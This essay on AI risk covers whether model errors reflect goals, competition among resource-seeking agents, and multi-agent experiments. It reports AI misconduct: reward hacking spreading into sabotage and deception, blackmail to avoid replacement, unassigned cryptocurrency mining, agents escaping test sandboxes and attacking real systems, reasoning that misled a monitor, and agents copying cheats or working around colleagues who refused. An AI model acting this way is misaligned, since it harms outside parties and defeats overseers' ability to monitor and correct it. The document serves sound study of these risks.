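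The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their consistent error (bias) shrank faster than their random error (variance), so they seem to have learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

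Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the random part of the error, and averaging ten cuts it to about a tenth. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

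### What random errors say about goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the random share of a model's errors is very little evidence of whether its goals conflict with ours. By that measure, a model with a tiny error, nearly all of it random, would count as extremely incoherent even though it could be very good at achieving its goals, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Similarly, Agent A may fail the fourth test every time because it never learned the technique, not because of its goals.

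*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also argues that the study assumes away AIs that hide their intentions. In the discussion under it, one of the study's authors replied that such an AI's errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. That is true only if the AI causes the outcome often enough. Suppose an agent deliberately breaks the fourth test in one run out of a hundred and otherwise does perfect work. By the study's formula, 99 per cent of its error is variance, even though every failure is deliberate and identical.

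In another reply, the research team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team also revised a blog post that had overstated what the results implied. But the author who defended the paper maintained that errors are less dangerous when they are mostly random, because copies of a model are then less likely to pursue the same bad outcome, or to pursue it for long. He expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

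The study is good evidence that making a model larger doesn't automatically remove its random errors. It is much weaker evidence about goals, partly because AI companies are working hard to build agents that stay on course through long tasks. One commenter also pointed out that an agent less coherent than its rival could still win if it was clever enough to make up for its incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important exception. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the model's makers wanted. Better models should close the first gap but won't close the second, so if the training rewards the wrong thing, a very capable model will go wrong consistently.

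### Three explanations of misconduct

When an AI agent does something nobody wanted, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have a goal that it carries from one task to another. It may have a habit, a way of acting that training rewarded and that similar situations trigger. Or it may be pursuing its assigned task by bad means. For example, an agent might take over a neighbouring computer while working on a calculation.

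| What researchers change | If it has a lasting goal of more computing power | If it has a habit | If it is using bad means to finish the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it enough computing power for the task | It takes the computer anyway | It may take the computer anyway | It leaves the computer alone |
| Give it an unrelated task that needs no computing power | It still looks for more | It does so only if the setting resembles its training | It doesn't look for more |
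| Block the route it used | It finds another, even after the task is over | It repeats the same attempt or gives up | It finds another until the task is done |

The explanations can overlap. An agent might habitually use bad means, and a strong enough habit of seeking high scores would be hard to tell apart from a goal.

### Cheating that generalises

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing what the trainers intended, for instance by looking up the answers. Hägele and colleagues' exception predicts this sort of consistent error, which can also affect how a model behaves in other situations.

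In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage research and to deceive people about its aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly disappeared. If the cheating itself had given the model a harmful goal, telling it this shouldn't have made so much difference. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to behave badly, which depended on how it interpreted its cheating.

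Anthropic ran a related test in 2026, using a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. The agent could get the answer to its task only by breaking into a simulated outside firm. None of Anthropic's eight production models did so. Researchers had also deliberately trained a variant of one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, in settings that encouraged reward hacking, and this variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

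The ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, so the extra training probably caused the variant to attack, which makes this look like a habit. It doesn't show a lasting goal, because breaking in was also the only way to finish the task. Researchers could add an honest solution and see whether the variant still attacked. If it did, they could reward it for leaving the firm alone and see whether it attacked anyway.

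### Avoiding replacement

Also in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan, and some made this threat in most runs.

Instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation like this, but it fits one version of the test badly. In that version, the researchers told the model that its replacement would share its goal. As Bostrom's point about copies implies, an agent that cared only about the goal would then have little reason to resist, yet some models still used blackmail. They may have placed some value on their own survival. They may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine uses a compromising letter.

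To tell these apart, researchers could vary the setting until it no longer resembled such a story, and make the model's survival hinder its assigned task. A model with a lasting wish to survive should keep protecting itself in dull situations, and by different means. But when Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. The blackmail tests therefore show that a model can act to protect itself in a particular setting, but they don't establish that it would in most others.

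### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported in March that an agent called ROME had "gone rogue" in training and started mining cryptocurrency. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was building the agent and described the episode in a technical paper.

The core of the story is accurate. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attack or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with their own logs and found that each burst coincided with the agent running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used graphics chips meant for training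 to mine cryptocurrency. No instruction had mentioned mining, and the agent's tasks didn't require it.

"Side business" implies a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools, but in their account of the discovery they don't explain what goal the mining served. They don't report where any coins went, whether the agent tried to spend them, or whether mining ever raised its reward. An agent that tries many commands in training may sometimes start a mining program without any plan for the proceeds, just as it might run any other program it had seen in its training data.

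ROME took computing resources that nobody had assigned to it, a real example of the behaviour that worries people. It looks more like a habit, or an accident of exploration, than a bad way of completing a task, since mining doesn't seem to have helped with any task. A lasting goal would be more plausible if the agent had saved the coins and used them in later work, or had looked for new machines after losing the old ones.

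### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to a combination of causes, including reward hacking and a reluctance to give up on impossible tasks. One of the training runs that produced the main model involved had rewarded, and so reinforced, increasingly elaborate cheating.

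The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. Agents apparently turned to illegitimate methods when they had no legitimate way to solve a task, which fits pursuit of the assigned task much better than pursuit of a separate goal.

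It is less clear what the agents took the task to be. Most had found the correct answer by cheating, some days earlier, but carried on because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the additional break-ins gained them nothing. The agents had studied the grader and changed their plans to suit it, which is more flexible than a simple habit. An agent that did this in every task could reasonably be said to have the lasting goal of getting good grades.

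Some agents also drifted from their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group, partly because they adopted goals from one another. Of these cases, this comes closest to the resource-gathering in the classic argument. But other agents noticed and refused to take part. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in such a test when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. If the models had pursued the same goal in every setting, this change should have had a smaller effect, unless they were hiding the goal.

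Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises, and the company later found a fourth. The instructions had said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. In July, Anthropic reported "no evidence" that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and thought the models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation.

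By September Anthropic had withdrawn the claim about sincerity. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so only about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

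The researchers then reran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the information it received. At one point, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. A clear statement that the target was real stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

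When the last thing the model had read was a reminder to stay within the limits of the task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs. When it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder, it stopped at once in 40 per cent. Without a reminder it never stopped. A system whose goal was to spread harmful software would have little reason to obey the reminder, and the reminder should not have lost its effect so quickly on a system that was simply doing its task as well as it could. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model carries on with a plan because it has already begun it.

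That momentum can last a long time. Mythos 5 settled on its plan after fewer than 70 actions and published the software after about 1,400. Proponents of the single-agent view expect capable systems to persist like this within a run. Error-incoherence doesn't measure such persistence because it compares separate attempts. Another Claude model behaved more like a hot mess. It stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but usually continued when researchers reran it from the same situation.

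The misconduct also did not rise steadily with capability. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training environments are probably part of the reason. The newer models did harm only after saying they thought the situation was fake. They were right, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

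### Goals that a system might hide

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The company's September assessment also found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to escape oversight. These findings depend on being able to identify a model's goals, and a capable model with a goal of its own might have reason to hide it.

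Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest method, but the reasoning can mislead. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half of them when it couldn't. The monitor had accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. A model's answers to direct questions can also mislead. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent of those it thought nobody in charge would read.

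Changing the situation and watching what the model does is more reliable than asking it about its goals, since it doesn't require an honest answer. Researchers would need to do this across many unrelated tasks, including some that the model can't easily recognise as tests. If an agent mined cryptocurrency while translating documents, found another way to mine after someone blocked the first, and accepted worse marks for its translations to keep mining, a lasting goal would be the best explanation.

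## Whether competition favours those who want only more resources

AI systems without lasting goals could still cause the catastrophe in Critch's production web if competition rewarded those that gathered resources fastest. Firms that spent anything on people's welfare would fall behind firms that reinvested everything, until only the latter remained. How soon that would happen, if at all, depends on how large a disadvantage the spending is.

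### How fast the biggest savers win

Suppose every actor in an economy, whether a person, a firm or a machine, earns the same return on its wealth. Its yearly income is a fraction r of its wealth, and it saves a share s of that income and spends the rest. Its wealth then grows at the rate r × s, so after t years it is e^(rst) times as large. If the economy as a whole saves a share S of its income, total wealth grows by a factor of G = e^(rSt). The actor's own wealth therefore grows by a factor of G^(s/S), and its share of the world's wealth changes by a factor of

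G^(s/S − 1)

The return and the number of years have dropped out of the formula, so the result depends only on the economy's total growth and how the actor's saving compares with the average. The table assumes that the average actor saves 99 per cent of its income.

| Share of income saved | Share of the world kept after 10,000-fold growth | Share kept after 100-million-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
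| 98% | 91% | 83% |
| 95% | 69% | 48% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

Christiano used similar figures in his discussion with Critch. He said that if he saved 95 per cent and the average was 99 per cent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In this model his share falls by only 31 per cent, and the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold to halve it. Christiano didn't show his working, but the fall would be close to half if actors spent from all their wealth and not only from their income. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, he spends 5 per cent of his wealth and the average actor spends 1 per cent. His share is then multiplied by 0.95/0.99 at each doubling. The economy doubles about 13.3 times as it grows 10,000-fold, which leaves him with 58 per cent of his original share.

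How much people who save 95 per cent lose to competition can depend heavily on whether they save 95 per cent of their income or of their wealth. If actors spent those same percentages of their wealth each year, rather than of their income, 10,000-fold growth at 5 per cent a year would take 189 years and Christiano would keep only 0.04 per cent of his original share.

A falling share doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. The actor who saves half its income keeps only about 1 per cent of its original share, but the economy is 10,000 times larger, so the actor is about 105 times as rich as at the start. If nobody can take its property, it can easily feed and house the people it cares about. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe, at their current standard of living, would take very little of such an economy. He adds that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers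 than this kind of competition moves in the other direction. Low-tax countries might gradually outgrow the rest, but he expects that to be slower still, and much less important than what countries seize from one another in wars.

### Advantages that don't come from saving

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when small advantages might decide who rules. He imagined two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on rules. The subculture builds fully automated companies, and A grows faster. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B encourages a similar subculture of its own to keep up.

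Suppose country A's economy grows by 6 per cent a year and country B's by 5 per cent. After 70 years, A's economy has almost doubled relative to B's. No single year's change would have justified an emergency summit, but B would probably feel it had to respond to the total change.

The savings model assumes that every actor earns the same return, but a lower return reduces an actor's share of wealth as much as a lower savings rate does. If an actor saves as much as everyone else but its return is a tenth lower, it keeps about 40 per cent of its original share after 10,000-fold growth.

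Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would earn more than people who want humanity to flourish but also invest for the future. Critch answered that the second group can often gain influence most easily by investing in the first group's companies or copying them. For example, a parent saving for her children may buy shares in the most ruthless firm on the market because it has the best returns. She loses nothing if she can later sell the shares and spend the money on her children, but Critch fears that by then the firm will be powerful enough to refuse to pay her.

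That still doesn't explain why the ruthless firm had better returns. Perhaps it happened to start first and then benefited from its size. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) surveys three schools of economic thought and finds that they agree more and more that increasing returns, which let a firm become more productive as it grows, are important. Increasing returns would make an early lead much more valuable, but they would help a well-meaning firm just as much if it started first.

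### What markets select for

Economists have long debated whether markets remove everyone who fails to maximise profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who argued in the 1950s that firms would come to behave like profit maximisers because the others would lose money and disappear. Alchian said that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can survive without maximising profit if they also fall short.

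Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a formula for who survives among traders in a financial market:

Survival index = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the value it puts on consumption next year relative to the same consumption this year. A more patient trader has a higher β. I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. It is zero if the beliefs are correct. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses almost everything.

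Suppose three traders bet every year on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well informed but impatient | 0.96 | 60% | −0.041 |
| Patient but slightly wrong | 0.99 | 50% | −0.030 |
| Patient but badly wrong | 0.99 | 40% | −0.091 |

The second trader ends up with nearly all the wealth, although its belief about the coin is wrong.

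The index doesn't depend on what the traders do with what they buy. If two traders are equally patient and well informed, one that spends its money on school meals does as well as one that spends it on paperclips. Traders in this kind of market fall behind through impatience or error, so kind traders fall behind only if they are more impatient or mistaken. Impatience can be a serious handicap, though. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, each trader spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth every period, as in the harsher version of the savings model. If β is 0.95 for one trader and 0.99 for another, the first trader's wealth halves relative to the second's in about 17 periods.

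The formula also relies on strong assumptions. Total consumption must stay within fixed limits, and the market must be complete, meaning that traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the result can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, overoptimistic traders may push up the price of an asset so far that well-informed traders prefer to spend their money now. That choice is sensible, but it means they save less and can lose out to the optimists.

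Rapid growth changes the result in a more worrying way. If everyone expects to be much richer in future, a trader who will soon have nearly enough has less reason to save than one who will value the billionth unit almost as much as the first. Fast growth can therefore favour the second trader even if the first trader has a higher survival index. A paperclip maximiser is like the second trader, and most people are more like the first. But a charity that wanted to help as many people as possible would share the paperclip maximiser's advantage, because it would always have more people to help.

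Firms that hoard earnings may also outlive firms that serve their owners. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which investors choose how much of a firm's earnings to take out as dividends. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly go bankrupt, because it never keeps enough money to survive a long run of losses. Firms that keep more have a chance of lasting forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that didn't maximise profits for their owners. This gives some support to the idea that selection can favour companies that don't serve their shareholders' interests, but the surviving firms are cautious and not particularly ruthless.

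### The race for empty space

The pressure to spend everything on growth might be strongest where nobody owns anything yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models civilisations that spread through space by sending out ships, which he calls seeds. Each seed tries to settle at an "oasis", such as a star, and build a colony that launches more seeds. The first to arrive keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see who could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

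Hanson assumes that colonies are free to choose how they expand, and that their values vary enough for selection to work on them. After long enough, the colonists at the frontier are those who can keep up the highest average speed, because those who stop to enjoy places rich in resources fall behind.

Selection also uses up what the frontier colonies produce. Suppose that, on average, two of the seeds from each colony survived to found new ones. Some colonists could then leave a little sooner, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves, and their descendants would pull ahead. Others could do the same until each colony had only one successful successor, however many seeds it launched. A colony might turn a whole star system into a million ships and lose all but one of them. If every colony had agreed to travel more slowly, they could have reached the same places with far more resources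 left.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a race for resources wouldn't necessarily destroy what people value. He imagined a civilisation of "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, competing against "Locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can race just as hard as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until they have claimed the most distant galaxies within reach.

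Until then, the Eudaimonians' only extra burden is the instructions for what to do at the end. A probe would already have to carry vast amounts of technical information, so Shulman estimated that these instructions might slow it down by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Random events such as collisions would matter much more than this delay.

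The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the competition for resources ends before this small handicap can add up to much. If space offered unlimited resources in every direction, the handicap would eventually be decisive. In the savings model, too, an actor's losses depend on how much growth is still to come.

In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of whatever was left if they controlled enough of the frontier at the start, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thinks engineers can build both into a probe and use error-correcting codes to protect its instructions over billions of years. Keeping the instructions intact is fairly easy, but it may be harder to make a machine that is still motivated to follow them after redesigning itself many times. His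 low estimate of the difficulty therefore assumes that someone has solved much of the alignment problem.

### When agreement can't help

Shulman's Eudaimonians succeed by copying their rivals. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) generalises this idea to the assumption that agents with good values can adopt any strategy that works for others. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

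Christiano imagines that an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent. The argument depends on the claim that each group can match the AI.

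The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this claim in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He separated two problems that he thinks people often confuse, including in Alexander's essay on Moloch. The first is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race in which both countries would rather have fewer weapons. The second is competition in which good values are a handicap, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. An agreement can in principle end an arms race because everyone involved wants it to stop, but it can't solve the second problem because the winners like the result.

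Suppose two powers are racing to claim 100 galaxies. To travel faster, either can burn 30 per cent of what it claims. If both burn or neither does, they claim 50 each. If only one burns, it claims 80.

| What a power does | Resources left to use, in galaxies | Resources burnt, in galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither power burns | 50 | 0 |
| Both burn | 35 | 15 |
| It burns and the other doesn't | 56 | 24 |
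| It doesn't burn and the other does | 20 | 0 |

If both powers want resources to use, each does better by burning, no matter what the other does, yet both would prefer a binding agreement not to burn. This is true even if one wants happy people and the other wants paperclips. But suppose one power is a locust in Carlsmith's sense, meaning that it wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. It cares about the last column, where the agreement gives it nothing, so it will burn. The other power then has to burn too or accept 20 galaxies.

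The two might still reach a deal. The other power could offer the locust 30 galaxies to burn completely and keep 70 for itself, which would be better for both than racing. But the locust would not want to stop at 30, so the deal would work only if someone could enforce it. If the locust valued territory for its own sake, every galaxy it gained would be one the other power lost, and they would have nothing to bargain over.

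Carlsmith lists less exotic ways strategy-stealing could fail. Good agents might refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. They may have fragile human bodies to protect. They may spend more effort making sure that their successors share their values, or lose time working out what they really want. A civilisation that debated for ten years before launching its first probes would lose a thousand times as much time as the Eudaimonians in Shulman's example. That delay is very short compared with billions of years of travel, but it could matter a great deal if the rivals started on the same planet.

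He admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he was free to pick whichever values would do best. Real competition may never produce an agent with exactly those values. But he thinks it gradually pushes agents toward them, since agents that begin to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it for something else.

Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful, perhaps by limiting space colonisation, reproduction or the growth of military power. This frightens him too, because whoever enforced such limits would need enormous power and might use it to stop people from experimenting or to crush any rival. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this kind of restraint.

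### Whether defence beats attack

Locusts, the actors that want only more resources, are much less dangerous if they can't take what others already have. If defence is easy, a slow-growing civilisation can keep its territory however large its neighbours become. In the savings model, the actor whose share has fallen to 1 per cent of what it was can then keep its 105-fold increase in wealth. But if attack is easy, a slow-growing civilisation's neighbours may take everything it has, so it has to build weapons as fast as they do. No treaty would help against locusts, because they would be happy to keep building weapons.

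*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives a physical reason to expect defence to win. Invading ships have to slow down when they reach another galaxy, and they must carry the fuel to do so because they can't count on finding anything there to help them brake. The attacker therefore has to accelerate that fuel as well as the ships. If each tonne of warship needed 19 tonnes of fuel to stop, the attacker would have to launch 20 tonnes for every tonne that arrived. A missile takes much less energy to send because it doesn't need to stop, but it can only destroy its target, which would gain little for an attacker that wanted the galaxy's resources.

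One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins at about 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter cautioned that the most efficient structures in space might be huge, slow targets that take a lot of resources to protect. The commenter also saw about a 40 per cent chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Strong borders would not protect against this, so civilisations might have to police one another even if conquest were impossible.

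Others disagree about how violent a colonised universe would be. An article in Nautilus uses ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading into space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed. On Earth, new weapons have often shifted the balance between attack and defence, which is a reason to be cautious about either forecast.

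### How competition can produce cooperation

Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that selection favours peaceful civilisations because aggressive ones destroy themselves soon after they invent sufficiently powerful weapons. The survivors would have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect, and would be the least likely to conquer the galaxy. But Sagan and Newman say this must be true of practically every state and individual in the surviving civilisations. If even one peaceful civilisation contained a few colonists who wanted to expand without limit, and nobody stopped them, their descendants could end up with most of the frontier.

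In a market, a bakery competes by making bread that people want, so competition makes it serve its customers better. When an audience member made this point, Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. The bakery serves people only as long as they can pay for bread.

Human evolution was competitive too, and it produced affection, fairness and the ability to cooperate with strangers. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always eliminate such traits. But people cooperate most readily with others who can help or harm them, and they have treated most other animals far worse. AI systems might similarly learn to cooperate with one another but not with people.

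Hanson (2008) thinks that which kinds of descendants fill the frontier will depend on how strongly people coordinate during a crucial period. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but little coordination happens on larger scales. A civilisation that agreed on rules before its colonies spread out might avoid the wasteful race in his earlier model. Agreeing on rules and catching anyone who broke them would be much harder once the colonies were light years apart.

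Competition might also work against the paperclip maximiser. An agent that insists on an unchanging goal has to check every copy and successor for even slight deviations. An agent that wants its successors to thrive, whatever their goals, can copy itself freely and try out new designs. If it grows faster as a result, competition will tend to remove agents with a single fixed goal. That makes a universe full of paperclips less likely, but competition would also work against any AI that was trying to stay loyal to human values while it redesigned itself.

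## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Competition may take many generations to change which kinds of agent survive, but agents can also change one another's behaviour within a single task. Researchers can already test this by giving the same job to one AI agent and to a group. The results are relevant to Christiano's reply to Critch. If agents that behave well alone also behave well together, aligning each AI should prevent most of the harm. If they don't, someone also has to fix how they interact.

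According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. For example, people may be able to correct each agent but not the group. Experiments have found that agents may split up a task so that none of them considers the whole, copy one another's cheating, learn to deceive because deception wins customers, or use up a resource they all need.

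### Splitting up a task

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with AI organisations on 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer would harm people. "AI organisations" is the paper's term for groups of agents that have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked an AI consultancy for a business plan, and each request was modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. One client was a bank that wanted to make its consumer loans 25 per cent more profitable. It had noticed that it earned most from poorer households and certain minority communities, who often refinanced or paid late fees. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal.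 The single agent received the same request with a list of the roles, and had to imagine the discussion between them.

Seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on its value to the client and on its ethics, meaning how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations produced more valuable proposals, but the single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, nearly half of the six-point range.

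Single agents also refused more often, and refusals scored close to full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. In the task about expanding a social media app, for instance, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

Human crowdworkers saw the same difference when they rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the organisations 0.38. Their instructions were to judge what would happen if the client carried out the plan, so cautious wording shouldn't have raised the scores. Only one person rated each proposal, and the ratings agreed only moderately with those of the AI graders, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

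Given the bank's request, for example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. An organisation of agents proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but these led mainly to a section on keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

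Dividing the work hid its purpose from some of the agents. An agent that only had to search the web or project the bank's revenue could do its job without thinking about the borrowers. A single agent had to consider the whole plan, including who would pay the fees.

The same problem appeared when a team of agents wrote software to recommend 50 news articles. The program was supposed to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation low. In one run, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. As a result, 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The ranking code looks more like a mistake than a ruthless business decision, although it raised views from 2.7 million to 4.1 million.

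The consultancies also worked around agents that refused to take part. The other agents stopped emailing them and sent their contributions to agents that were still willing. Suppose five agents each independently refuse a harmful job half the time. If the work goes ahead whenever at least one is willing, the group refuses only once in 32 attempts. The same five agents would refuse 31 times in 32 if any one of them could stop the work.

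Real agents aren't independent, especially if they run on the same model. The forum post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* describes agents that generally took the same actions in the same situations. But agents with different roles see different parts of the job, which makes it more likely that some will carry on when others refuse.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without, and found that structure alone made little difference to the problem. Asking agents to review one another's work wasn't a reliable safeguard either. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. One approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though the reviewer's own code was more balanced.

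A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped much more. The ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the consultancy tasks and nearly disappeared in a task about deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. However, the gap stayed about the same in the news task. Consultancies using Opus 4.5 also still occasionally produced very unethical plans.

The organisations' advantage in business value also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06. A company that cared only about profit might therefore prefer a consultancy of older agents. Critch worries about this kind of pressure.

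Results varied across the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in groups. GPT-5 mini often failed to send its emails properly, so its groups got worse business results than single agents. Shen and colleagues say in a blog post about the study that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents. The harm in their experiments comes from how agents share a task, but its size depends heavily on which model the agents use.

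### Copying a colleague's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. That total counts an agent again each time it submitted work in a new round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written to get round the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

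Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their colleagues' code, usually with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. The figures below come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| No colleagues' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by colleagues | 4% |
| A colleague's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
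| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also started cheating without one. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. The first agents to cheat therefore did so because they believed the system would accept it, not because of other agents.

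Agents readily copied a cheat once it was in the record. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and 74 of 84 still did so when Vaid removed the labels. Approval encourages copying, but agents can copy a working example without it.

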